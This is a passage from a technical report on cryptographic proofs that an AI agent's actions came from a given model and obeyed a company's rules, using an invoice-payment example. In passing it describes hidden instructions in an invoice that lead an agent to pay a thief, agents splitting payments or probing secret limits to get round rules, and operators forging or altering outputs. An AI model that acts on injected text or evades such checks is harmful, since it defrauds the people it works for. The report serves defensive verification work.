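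The statement also has to cover where the output ends. Otherwise, if the model writes "pay 240 euros once the manager has approved it", a provider could cut the output to "pay 240 euros" and still have a valid proof, because the model did compute those words correctly. Sable therefore requires the output to end with a stop token or at an agreed maximum length.

### A sumcheck in numbers

Most of a model's computation is multiplying weights by intermediate values and adding up the products. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a checker confirm a long sum of this kind with very little work.

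Take the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the values 2, 1, 3, 5. The provider claims that the products add up to 33. Both sides first turn each list into a function of two variables that gives the listed numbers when X and Y are 0 or 1:

w(X, Y) = 1 + 2X + Y and a(X, Y) = 2 + X − Y + 3XY.

For example, w(1, 0) and a(1, 0) are the third numbers in their lists, and both equal 3. The functions also have values at other points, which the protocol uses to detect false claims.

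1. The provider adds w·a for Y = 0 and Y = 1, leaves X open and sends the result, p(X) = 4 + 15X + 10X². The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 4 + 29 = 33.
2. The checker picks a random X, say 3, and computes p(3) = 139. The provider must now show that w·a at X = 3 adds up to 139 over the two values of Y.
3. The provider sends q(Y) = 35 + 61Y + 8Y². The checker confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 35 + 104 = 139, picks Y = 2 and computes q(2) = 189.
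4. The checker confirms that w(3, 2) · a(3, 2) = 9 · 21 = 189.

If the provider claims 34 instead, it has to send a false polynomial in step 1. It could send 4 + 16X + 10X², which passes the first check because 4 + 30 = 34. But at X = 3 this gives 142 instead of 139, so the provider has another false claim to defend, and the multiplication in step 4 will expose it unless a later challenge lands where a false polynomial agrees with the true one. This lie would have escaped in the first round only if the challenge had been X = 0, where the two polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, and Sable draws its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a lie is very unlikely to escape by chance.

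The checker could have added four products directly, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of products, so a million products need 20 rounds. The provider opens the commitment to the weights at the point (3, 2) and proves that the value w(3, 2) is right, so the checker doesn't have to compute it. The other factor, a(3, 2), depends on the output of the previous layer of the model, so it becomes a claim about that layer. In this way, the proof works backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the checker knows. With the Fiat–Shamir method, anyone can check the finished proof.

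### Rounding and curves

A model also rounds numbers and applies nonlinear functions such as the exponential. Sumcheck alone handles these operations badly, so proof systems use lookup tables for them.

Suppose the model has to divide 420 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, and the provider says the answer is 26. The checker needs to know only that 420 + 8 − 16 · 26 = 12 is in a table of the numbers 0 to 15. An answer of 25 would give 28 and 27 would give −4, neither of which is in the table. For a curve, the table contains pairs of inputs and outputs.

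A method called LogUp checks many lookups together. If the model looks up 1, 1 and 3, the provider states that it used the entry 1 twice and the entry 3 once. The checker then tests at a random Z whether

1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side comes from the lookups and the right side from the table. If the provider had looked up 7, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 7), which no choice of counts on the right could produce.

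All these calculations are modulo a prime p, which is about 2.1 billion in Sable. An equation can hold modulo p and still be false for ordinary numbers, just as a twelve-hour clock shows the same time at 1:00 and 13:00. Solberg therefore proves a bound for every step, showing that no number gets large enough to wrap around. LogUp has a similar problem, because p copies of an invalid value cancel out and go undetected. A run of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion), which is fewer than p.

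### Why the model has to change

Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the processor handles at once. Even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and that may change every later token.

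A provider that fixes or records all these conditions can reproduce a run exactly, but the methods above work only on a single exact function of whole numbers. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version. Its weights and the inputs to its matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and tables replace the curves. Published rules determine every rounding step and every random choice of token, so the same weights, prompt and seed always give the same output.

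### A whole transcript in one pass

An agent's run alternates between text that the model writes and text that its tools return. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, prove both kinds together. They assume that the provider may swap the model or invent tool results, even when the software that coordinates the agent runs on the user's own device. Applied to the invoice, such a proof would have these parts:

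| Text in the transcript | Where it came from | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| "Check this invoice and pay it" | The company | It matches the company's own copy |
| "Open the invoice" | The model | The model chose each token |
| The invoice's text | A file tool | The tool really returned it |
| "Pay 240 euros to account 17" | The model | The model chose each token |
| "Accepted" | The bank | The bank's server really sent it |
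| "I paid 240 euros" | The model | The model chose each token |

Although the model writes one token at a time, zkAgent avoids making a separate proof for each token by using the causal mask, a rule built into most language models. Under this rule, the model can use only the first 50 tokens when it processes the 50th. The bank's later answer therefore can't affect the calculation that led to the payment request.

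The provider can feed the finished transcript through the model once, which gives the same next-token scores at each position as the original run. The proof compares every token the model wrote with the scores at the position before it. Sable does the same for a single reply.

This works only if later text also has no effect on the integer version of the model. An integer model needs scales that set how finely it rounds. If the provider chose them from the whole transcript, the bank's answer could change how the model rounded numbers while writing the earlier payment request. zkAgent sets the scales from the weights alone, and Wang and colleagues say an honest provider can then always produce a proof.

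Sable sets some scales separately for each token, which also keeps later text from interfering. However, its integer model has no defined result if certain numbers leave their allowed range. Solberg found no text that caused this in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 deliberately strange sequences, but he accepts that someone who knows the weights might still find some. A supplier could then perhaps put such text in an invoice to make the agent's run impossible to prove.

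For tool results, zkAgent adds smaller proofs and links them to the transcript. If a result came from an outside server, its proof uses zkTLS, with the notaries or relays described in the previous section. If the provider ran the tool itself, it can use a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine), which proves that a given program ran correctly. For example, a zkVM could prove that a program added the invoice's lines and got 240.

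One pass over the transcript is enough only if each call to the model continues the same text. Many agents shorten or summarize old messages when a conversation gets long, so later calls use a different text. The provider would then need another pass over the new text and a proof that the summary came from the old one.

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a transcript of 512 tokens, which a long invoice could fill. zkAgent generated the proof 767 times as fast as *zkGPT*, an earlier system by Qu, Sun and colleagues that proves a model's computation but not an agent's tool calls. The zkAgent abstract also reports a complete proof for a real coding assistant, but it names neither the model nor the tools, so the result doesn't show how zkAgent would perform on the far larger models in current agents.

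*NANOZK* instead splits the work by model layer, with a separate proof of constant size for each layer. The checker has to confirm that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Otherwise, a provider could combine valid proofs from different runs.

### Proving the agent's program

A proof can also cover the program around the model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent by a commitment to its program, recorded on a blockchain. To deal with another party, the agent provides a zkVM proof that it is running that program. If the operator changes the code, it no longer matches the commitment. An ordinary signing key can't reveal the change, because altered software can use the same key.

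The zkVM records the program's state after each instruction and turns the processor's rules into equations that the record must satisfy. The proof shows that the committed program produced the stated output, and the program's private inputs stay hidden.

To cover several turns, Lin and colleagues use recursive proofs, in which one proof confirms that another is valid. In general, the proof for the first turn in such a chain shows that the program went from its starting state to state 1. The proof for the second turn shows that the first proof is valid and that the program went from state 1 to state 2. A checker who verifies the proof for the tenth turn therefore also gets assurance about the first nine turns without checking them separately.

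Whether this gives the "complete execution provenance" that Lin and colleagues describe depends on what runs inside the zkVM. If the program asks a model for a decision over the internet, the model's answer is an input to the program. When that answer is "pay 240 euros", the proof shows what the program did with it, but not that the advertised model wrote it.

The program also checks the owner's biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, against a stored template. A proof can show that the program made this comparison correctly, but not that a living person was in front of the sensor.

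### Sable: every token of an open model

Sable proves complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and from two newer Qwen3 models. The published commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over the integer weights. Anyone can check which weights the proof covers, without trusting the provider, by downloading the original model, applying the published conversion program and recomputing the root.

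The conversion makes the model somewhat worse. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia passages, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had 8.3 percent higher perplexity than the usual 16-bit version, while a common 8-bit floating-point version had 0.7 percent higher perplexity. The integer and 16-bit versions had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3 percent of positions. Solberg traces about a third of the integer version's perplexity increase to the 8-bit numbers used in the attention calculation and has not found the cause of the rest.

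The Qwen3 models' scores fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. That loss seems acceptable for many uses, but a model's behaviour can change even when its scores stay similar. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version.

Anyone with the published commitment, the prompt and the output can check a Sable proof without the weights. The proof is not zero-knowledge, however, because it reveals some numbers from inside the computation, including parts of the encoded weights.

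Sable encodes a column of 2²³ weights as 2²⁴ numbers, in such a way that any half of them is enough to recover the whole column. It stores them in 2²² groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. After T proofs, a collector can expect to have a share of

1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

of the groups. This reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. A busy provider could hand out that many in a day, and its customers could pool them to reconstruct the model.

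An open model's weights are already public, so they can't be stolen. Prompts are more of a concern, because a proof that covers several requests exposes data from all of them to everyone who checks it. Solberg says a provider should combine requests in one proof only if they all belong to one client or if an auditor has the right to see them all.

### FlashProve: hidden weights, but often only one token

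A firm that wants to keep its model's weights secret needs a proof that is actually zero-knowledge. Anthropic published a research prototype for this, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

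Solberg, who built Sable, compares the two systems in his paper. The differences matter for what a checker learns:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secret | No | Yes |
| Tokens checked | All that the model generated | One by default, or the whole reply under a looser rule |
| Random choice of tokens | Checked against the seed | Not checked |
| Reply that the provider cut short | Fails | Passes as a shorter reply |
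| Longest text | 16,384 tokens in tests | 1,024 tokens |
| Use of one commitment | No limit on the number of proofs | About 16 million requests |

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical paper. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights, and this version doesn't protect against that. The hidden commitment limits the number of requests because the provider has to prepare it again after about 688,000 batches of 24.

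By default, the proof checks only one token, which is a serious limitation for an agent. It shows that the integer model would have produced that token after the preceding text, but it takes that text as given. If the model wrote "pay 240 euros to the account ending 17" and the operator changed 240 to 2400, a proof covering only "17" would probably still pass, because the model would copy the same account number from the invoice either way. Infobae repeats Anthropic's description that the check fails if the text does not come from the committed model, but for a whole reply this requires checking every token.

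FlashProve can check every token, but with a looser rule that also accepts some tokens other than the model's top choice. The rule is probably looser because the integer model differs from the one that providers normally run. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched the integer model's top choices at every token. This is consistent with the disagreement Solberg cites, at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. At those rates, if disagreements were independent, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 1 to 3 percent of the time.

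A looser rule lets honest replies pass but also makes cheating easier. A cheaper model often writes text that a better model would also give a high probability, so some of its replies might pass too. The threshold for matching prose in Zhou's audit protocol has the same problem. For a payment, the checker could require the amount and account to match the model's top choice exactly, and use the looser rule for the rest.

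Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to avoid the integer model altogether. His system is meant to prove ordinary floating-point runs, including random sampling, by checking that each operation followed set rules for rounding. He reports no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. This is good evidence that honest runs pass, but it doesn't measure how far a dishonest provider could change an answer by choosing the most favorable rounding at every step. If the method works, providers could keep serving the models they already have, which would remove one of the main obstacles to using such proofs.

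Customers can't get a FlashProve proof with a reply from Claude. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to add the system to its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The payment can still be wrong even if the company has a valid proof that covers every token of the agent's run. The model may have misread 420 as 240, and the proof will only show that it followed its weights exactly. It may also have followed hidden text in the invoice that told it to pay a thief. In that case, the proof is still useful because it shows that the account came from the model's output and that nobody at the operator changed the request afterwards. That could decide who has to pay for the loss.

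The proof also concerns the integer model, so the provider has to serve that model. If the provider answers with the usual floating-point version and tries to prove the reply later, even an honest answer will often fail an exact check. Solberg wrote software that serves Sable's integer model directly, which solves this problem for customers who accept that model. But a provider might use it only for customers who ask for proofs in advance, and those proofs would give everyone else no assurance. The company should also look for test results from the integer model, since results for the original may not apply to it.

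The checker also needs the complete prompt. Otherwise, an operator might add a hidden instruction such as "when two accounts are listed, use the second", and the output would be correct for a prompt the company never saw. Solberg requires the provider to hand over the full text, including its own instructions to the model, and tells the client to convert that text into tokens itself. Operators who consider their instructions a trade secret will not like this. They could commit to the instructions and prove they used the committed text, but the company would still not know what it contains.

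zkAgent's proof also inherits the weaknesses of its evidence for tool results, such as a dishonest notary or a false answer from the bank. Likewise, a zkVM can prove that a program added up the lines of an invoice correctly when the invoice itself is a forgery.

The proof that the model wrote a request also doesn't show that the runtime sent it unchanged. The checker has to compare the model's output with the outgoing request, so the evidence from the bank session has to include that request, with the amount and the payee.

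### What the checker still has to trust

Even a proof that anyone can check rests on mathematical assumptions. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions. Solberg calculates that a false statement has at most a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing per attempt, so a cheater who made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have at most about a 1 in 9 trillion chance of succeeding. This calculation assumes that the hash function behaves perfectly randomly, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

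Some other proof systems begin with a trusted setup, in which one or more people generate public values from a secret and then destroy the secret. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. KZG, one of the commitment methods that Lin and colleagues allow in their definition of a zkVM, needs such a setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a system that also uses recursive proofs but needs no trusted setup. A company choosing between systems should ask whether each one needs a trusted setup, because it can rarely find out later whether someone kept the secret.

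A mistake in the equations is probably a more realistic danger than a broken hash function. If the equations omit a condition, a proof can be valid for a computation the model never performed. While testing Sable, Solberg built a forgery that changed every token a small model generated. The finished system rejects it, but would have accepted it if one equation had been written slightly differently, so that a number could grow too large and wrap around. Such tests find only mistakes someone thought to look for.

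FlashProve's developers therefore wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They proved that this verifier accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also warned that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

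The program that makes FlashProve's proofs has no formal verification either. An error in it can't get a false statement accepted, because the verifier would reject the proof. But it could reveal the weights, for example by generating the random masks badly. The checker therefore relies on the verifier's code, while the model's owner needs the prover's code to keep the weights secret.

Machine-checked proofs also need review by people. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how his company, Succinct, used Claude to translate the main theorems of a new zero-knowledge method into Lean. The method rests on 30 pages of cryptographic arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence for the theorems but not a replacement for peer review. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem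 covers what a customer needs.

Finally, the checker needs the right commitment. Solberg insists that it must not come from the server that makes the proof, because that server could commit to a cheap model and then produce valid proofs for that model's answers. The same applies to the tables and other constants outside the weights, because a provider that chose its own tables could change how the model behaves. For an open model, the company can recompute all of these values or have someone else do it.

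If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't recompute the commitment, so a proof shows only that the provider used the same weights each time. The provider could have committed to a small model under the name of its best one from the start. Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators use proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one on sale. If the evaluators published the commitment with their results, the company could check its agent's proofs against that commitment instead of relying on the model's name.

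## Can an agent prove it obeyed a rule without showing its data?

A checker may need to know only that the payment obeyed the owner's rule. Proving this takes much less work than proving which model wrote the payment request, because the proof covers only the payment and the rule, not the model's billions of weights. Zhou's audit protocol also reduces the work by proving only that two texts match. That proof should take less than a second, compared with about two minutes to prove one pass through a model with seven billion parameters.

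Suppose an insurer covers the company against payment fraud, on condition that the agent pays only approved suppliers and stays within a limit for each invoice. The company doesn't want the insurer to see its suppliers, its amounts or even the limit, so it gives the insurer a commitment to the limit and another to the supplier list. An auditor checks that the actual limit and list are reasonable and match the commitments. Without this check, the company could commit to a limit too high to restrict any payment. The operator then has to prove that the 240-euro payment was within the limit and went to a supplier on the list, without revealing anything else.

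### Comparing hidden numbers

A hash-based commitment hides the amount but is awkward to calculate with. A Pedersen commitment makes addition and subtraction easy. Let B again be the fixed curve point that everyone knows, and D a second point, chosen so that nobody knows which multiple of B it is. The operator commits to the amount v and the company to the limit L, using random numbers r and t:

C₁ = vB + rD, C₂ = LB + tD.

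The insurer subtracts the first commitment from the second and gets

C₂ − C₁ = (L − v)B + (t − r)D,

which is a commitment to the amount left under the limit, here 260 euros. The operator, which knows L and t from the company, then proves that 240 and 260 both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. If the amount were 600, the difference would be −100, which in this arithmetic is an enormous number far outside the range. The amount needs its own check because the operator could otherwise commit to −1,000 euros, which would leave 1,500 under the limit.

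A simple way to prove that a number lies in the range is to commit to each of its 32 binary digits. The operator shows that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which, using the same kind of either-or proof as in the designated-verifier signature. The insurer multiplies the digit commitments by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, adds the results and checks that they total C₁.

The company's commitment to its approved payees is the root of a Merkle tree of their accounts. An ordinary Merkle proof would reveal the account, so the operator proves in zero knowledge that it knows an account and the hashes leading from it to the root.

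### How a rule becomes polynomials

Most company rules combine several conditions, and someone has to translate them into equations before a proof system can check them. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) translates them by giving every statement a number that is 0 if the statement is true and positive if it is false.

| Statement | Its number |
|---|---|
| a equals b | (a − b)² |
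| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P · Q |
| P holds for every payment | The sum of P over all payments |
| a is less than b | 0 if true, 1 if false |

Suppose the approved accounts are 12, 17 and 31. The payee's account a is on the list if it equals 12 or 17 or 31, which becomes

(a − 12)² · (a − 17)² · (a − 31)².

For account 17, the middle factor is 0, so the product is 0. For account 20, the product is 64 · 9 · 121 = 69,696. The full rule adds the limit check to this product. A payment of 240 euros to account 17 gives 0 + 0 = 0, while a payment of 600 euros to the same account gives 0 + 1 = 1. If the company also allows larger payments with a manager's approval, the limit check gets an extra factor that is 0 when the manager has approved.

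The squares stop errors from cancelling out. Without them, a 3 from one condition and a −3 from another would add up to 0, and the payment would pass even though it broke both conditions.

Gabbay covers many payments with one formula by putting them in the columns of a table and turning each row into a polynomial. Amounts of 240 and 420 become 60 + 180X, which equals 240 at X = 1 and 420 at X = 2. A column can also point to another column it builds on. In Gabbay's example, a table that includes 2² = 4 must also include 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, or the check fails. A limit on the month's total spending could work the same way, with each running total pointing to the one before.

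These formulas are exact for ordinary whole numbers, but many proof systems calculate modulo a prime, where a sum of squares can be 0 even when its terms are not. Modulo 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 0. The "less than" entry is only a definition, which a proof system must implement with binary digits or a lookup table. A practical compiler therefore can't just copy the formulas. Gabbay suggests Zinc, a proof system that works with integers, as one possible target, but describes the compiler as ongoing work and reports no timings.

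The certificate would contain the proposed action, the proof, the public data needed to check it, and identifiers for the rule, the compiler version and the proof system's settings. The bank or a gateway would reject any payment whose certificate fails. Gabbay stresses that a certificate can't show that the rule was the right one. If the limit applies to each payment, an agent can split a 900-euro bill into two payments of 450 euros and produce a valid certificate for each.

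### A gateway for hidden amounts

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and measured a system for rules of this kind. In his main example, a trading agent wants to place a $7.35 million order for a client. A separate risk agent has to confirm that the order is at most $10 million but doesn't need to know the amount.

A governance team writes and signs the rules, so a compromised agent can't register a looser limit for itself. When the risk agent needs to check an order, a gateway issues a one-time number and combines it with the order's reference, the rule's version and the names of both agents. A proving program next to the order data commits to the amount and makes a proof that is valid only for this combination. The gateway checks the proof, adds an entry to a hash-chained log and notifies the risk agent that the order may proceed. Hostile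 text in a prompt can make an agent misreport the order, but it can't make the gateway accept a false proof, because the gateway contains no language model.

The system uses Bulletproofs, which makes range proofs much shorter than the digit-by-digit method does and needs no trusted setup. On one virtual processor core, a 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. A digit-by-digit proof took about three quarters of a second to make and about the same to check, and was 28.3 KB long.

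Gopalakrishna reports that a complete limit check takes 608 bytes, but by his own formula that is the size of one range proof, and the check needs two. Combining both would take 672 bytes and probably about twice the time, which is still fast enough for nearly any agent. He has not yet benchmarked list membership, so there is no comparable figure for the approved-supplier half of the invoice rule.

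All the attacks by a dishonest prover failed in testing. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for another request or rule version, and rules without the governance team's signature. In one test, the prover committed to 2 in place of a binary digit and failed in all 2,000 random attempts to forge the proof that it was 0 or 1. Even billions of random attempts would have essentially no chance against a correct implementation, so this test could reveal only a gross mistake. Gopalakrishna calls it a sanity check and relies on the published security proofs for the rest.

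The gateway protects the action only if nothing can bypass it, so the trading venue has to refuse every order without a valid proof. The gateway and anyone watching the network can still see which rule an agent used and when. A burst of order-limit checks suggests somebody is about to trade, even if the amounts stay hidden.

### A valid proof about a false number

If the agent paid 2,400 euros, the operator can still commit to 240 and send the insurer a valid proof that the committed number is at most 500. Nothing connects that number to the payment. Adding an invoice or order number doesn't help, because it identifies the payment without showing how much money moved.

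Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a greater obstacle than the computation needed to generate proofs. His claim that no comparable work resolves the gap may be true of the agent-policy systems he compares, but DECO had already connected proofs to what a web server sent.

His own solution combines the proof with protected hardware. The hardware signs a hash of the commitment, rule, one-time number and order reference, so nobody can attach its signed statement to a different commitment. The proof's challenges depend on a hash of that statement, so nobody can replace the statement either. But he tested this with a mock authority whose signing seed anyone can derive, so the test shows that the steps fit together, not that the design is secure. Real hardware would identify the program that supplied the amount, but the operator could still give that program a false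 amount unless its encrypted connection to the order database ended inside the protected area.

The insurer could instead ask the bank about the payment, but to specify which payment it meant, it would need to know the details that the company wants to hide. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this conflict has no general solution when the outside source only answers questions.

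One counterexample uses a huge table of random bits. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the row's label is the secret. Both sides can look up any bit, but only by giving the label of its row. A cheating prover can pick any row and behave exactly as if it were all zeros. The verifier can expose the lie only by looking up that row, which requires the label. Any protocol that reliably catches cheats must therefore let the verifier learn the secret, even when the prover is honest. Giving the verifier more time doesn't help, and neither does adding a second AI system to argue against the prover.

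The theorem rules out some checks of this kind in zero knowledge, but not all of them. A bank's records aren't random, so a special method might exist for a particular question about them. But a company can't assume one exists for every rule it might write.

### Proving a rule over a signed receipt

The conflict disappears if the source signs its answers. The verifier can then check a signature instead of asking the source again, and the prover can move that check into the zero-knowledge proof. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation that relies on outside answers, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

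If the bank issues signature receipts, the operator can prove the following to the insurer:

"I know a receipt and a signature such that

- the signature passes with the bank's public key,
- the receipt confirms the payment with transaction number N,
- its amount is at most the committed limit, and
- its payee is on the committed list."

The operator can no longer substitute 240 for 2,400, because it would need the bank's signature on a false receipt. The transaction number has to be public, because otherwise the operator could use a harmless receipt from last month. The insurer also needs to know from another source that transaction N is the payment in question.

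The amount, the payee and the signature stay hidden. The signature must be hidden because the insurer could otherwise test guesses about the amount and payee against it, as it could with a bare hash.

A MAC receipt would not work here if the operator has the key, because the operator could tag "240 euros" itself and then prove that the tag is valid. Basu writes that receipts and proofs can in principle be combined, but he means two separate checks, with a proof for the model's computation and a receipt for its claims. In the signed version, the receipt is the proof's input, so one check covers both the bank's statement and the company's rule.

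The protocol that Chiesa and colleagues describe is interactive, so it convinces only the party that takes part. The operator could use the Fiat–Shamir method to produce a proof that anyone can check with the bank's public key and the two commitments. The company could also make a designated-verifier proof, which would convince only the insurer.

The insurer still has to trust the bank to sign only true answers and to protect its key. The proof hides the payment details from the insurer, but the bank still sees them. If the operator's own gateway signs the receipts, the proof keeps the company's data private but gives no protection against a dishonest operator. A notarized web session can replace the bank's signature, but then the insurer has to trust the notary.

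A Sello receipt is encrypted and holds only hashes, so the operator would need the company's help to decrypt it, and the proof would have to cover the decryption and the hashing of the full request. A plain signed receipt with separate fields for the amount and payee would make the proof much smaller.

### What a permission has to include

Checking a receipt comes too late to stop a bad payment. To prevent one, the operator has to prove beforehand that the request obeys the rule, and the proof must not work for any other request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a permission as a proof that ties together four things:

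- The agent. Otherwise another agent could use the permission.
- The request. Otherwise a permission to pay 240 euros could cover 2,400.
- The context, such as whether the agent is working on a test system or a live one.
- The rule, including its version.

The proof also includes a one-time number and a time, and the gateway keeps a list of used numbers to stop anyone from using a permission twice.

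The prototype covers only part of this. It leaves out the context and builds one fixed rule into the proof system. Making a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, but both times include starting the software on every run.

The proof's link to the request is doubtful. The paper defines the proof as covering a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan. Proving one SHA-256 hash normally takes tens of thousands of constraints, but the whole prototype has 531, so the software almost certainly computes the hash outside the proof. If so, a dishonest agent could have a harmless plan checked and attach the hash of a different plan.

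Even the full model covers only whether a request is permitted. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that the runtime can get approval for one request and send another, or wait to send the approved request until circumstances have changed. They leave this problem to receipts or protected hardware.

### When a smart contract is the checker

On a blockchain, the same transaction can check a permission and carry out the action. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) is a draft standard for doing this on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. It builds on two other unfinished standards.

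Its privacy goal differs from the insurer's because the payment is public and the rule is secret. A card company, for example, keeps its fraud rules secret so that criminals can't read them and get around them. The owner of the rules runs a program that checks each proposed payment and produces a "verdict" with a zero-knowledge proof. A contract called the guard checks the proof before the payment goes ahead.

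Public verifiability is necessary here because anyone can read a contract's code and stored data. If the guard checked MAC receipts, its key would be public and anyone could forge receipts. The guard couldn't be a designated verifier either, because anyone could use its private key to make false proofs.

Before releasing a payment, the paying contract hashes the exact call, including the recipient and the amount, and compares the result with the hash in the verdict. The operator therefore can't get approval for 240 and then send 2,400. This also closes the source-integrity gap for the payment, because the contract hashes the same call it is about to execute. The gap remains for facts from outside the blockchain, such as whether the supplier delivered the goods.

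A verdict also names the only address that may use it. Without this, someone could copy a verdict from a pending transaction and use it first. Each verdict works once and expires at a set time.

| | Authorization model | Gopalakrishna's gateway | ERC-8354 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Commitment to its secret key | Names of both agents | ID number, which the guard looks up if the rule's owner has chosen a registry |
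| Action | Hash of the request | Order reference | Hash of the exact call |
| Rule | Hash of its code and version | Signed rule with a version number | Hash of a secret set of rules |
| Link to execution | None | The service must refuse calls without a proof | Check and payment in one transaction |

The draft distinguishes between kinds of refusal. In the interface code published by Ethereum, "denied" means a rule blocked the action, for example because the payee is on a blocklist, while "not permitted" means nothing allowed it, for example because the payee isn't on an approved list. This distinction helps an honest agent's owner understand a refusal, but an attacker also learns more about the rules from it.

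An agent that can keep asking for verdicts could find a secret limit between 1 and 1,024 euros in about ten tries, by halving the range each time. So Fatonie and colleagues' claim that no observer, including the agent, learns the rules is too strong for simple rules.

### When the answer is always "allow"

A rule's owner could commit to a rule that allows everything, and proofs of compliance with it would pass. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge this in their draft and warn that a verdict is not evidence of a safe policy. The remedy is to show the rules to an auditor, who can check them against the public commitment. The registry keeps the hashes of old versions, so the auditor can also check the rules that applied to a past payment.

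The program that applies the rules is harder to judge. ERC-8354 gives the secret rules as data to one fixed program, called an interpreter, so the owner can change the rules every week without replacing the verifier on every blockchain. But Fatonie and colleagues admit in their July 2026 forum post about the idea, *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, that an interpreter which ignores its rules and always answers "allow" would still produce valid proofs. The proof shows that the chosen interpreter ran and gave this answer. An auditor who checked only the rules would not detect the faulty interpreter.

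The forum post recommended a machine-checkable proof that the interpreter matches a readable definition of the policy language. The current draft only suggests that owners who need such assurance publish a permanent record of the interpreter's origin and review. Such a record makes it easier to blame someone for a false claim but doesn't ensure that the claim is true. Only the rules need to be secret, so a better safeguard would be to publish the interpreter's source code. Outsiders could then review the code, build it themselves and check that it matches the program key in the registry. They would have to repeat this whenever the key changed, because the owner can replace the interpreter and so change what every later verdict means.

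The reference implementation doesn't yet show whether the idea works in practice. Its contract tests use a mock verifier instead of checking real proofs. A separate proof program enforces the conditions on the action's hash, the single-use number and the permitted address, but the draft's list of what the program enforces doesn't include evaluating secret rules.

Ethereum's *ERC-8196* is closer to the company's original problem. It describes a wallet that pays only if the agent proves that the payment follows a policy set by the money's owner. The company would know the rule because it wrote it, but it would still have to make sure that the checking program applied the rule correctly.

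## What do receipts and proofs cost?

Producing and checking evidence about an agent's action takes work and hardware, and the evidence takes up space when people send or store it. Different parties often bear these burdens. The bank produces the receipts it signs, and the company in the invoice example checks them. For a proof of the model's run, the provider needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), while an ordinary computer is usually enough for the checker.

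### Receipts

Figuera timed Sello, in which the service signs and encrypts each receipt, on an Apple M2 laptop that was also doing other work. Over runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. About one receipt in a hundred took longer than 1.5 milliseconds to create. A bank that handles 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core to create receipts. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

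A receipt takes up 467 bytes however long the request or the answer is, because it contains only their hashes. The proof that the log contains the receipt added 253 bytes in Figuera's tests, but he used a simulated log. In a real log with a million entries, the 20 or so hashes in the proof would take up about 640 bytes on their own. The company also needs space for the original requests and answers.

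Figuera didn't measure how long it takes to submit a receipt to a public log. Submission probably takes far longer than the cryptography, because the receipt has to be sent over the network and some logs collect entries into batches first. The agent doesn't have to wait for it to finish, though.

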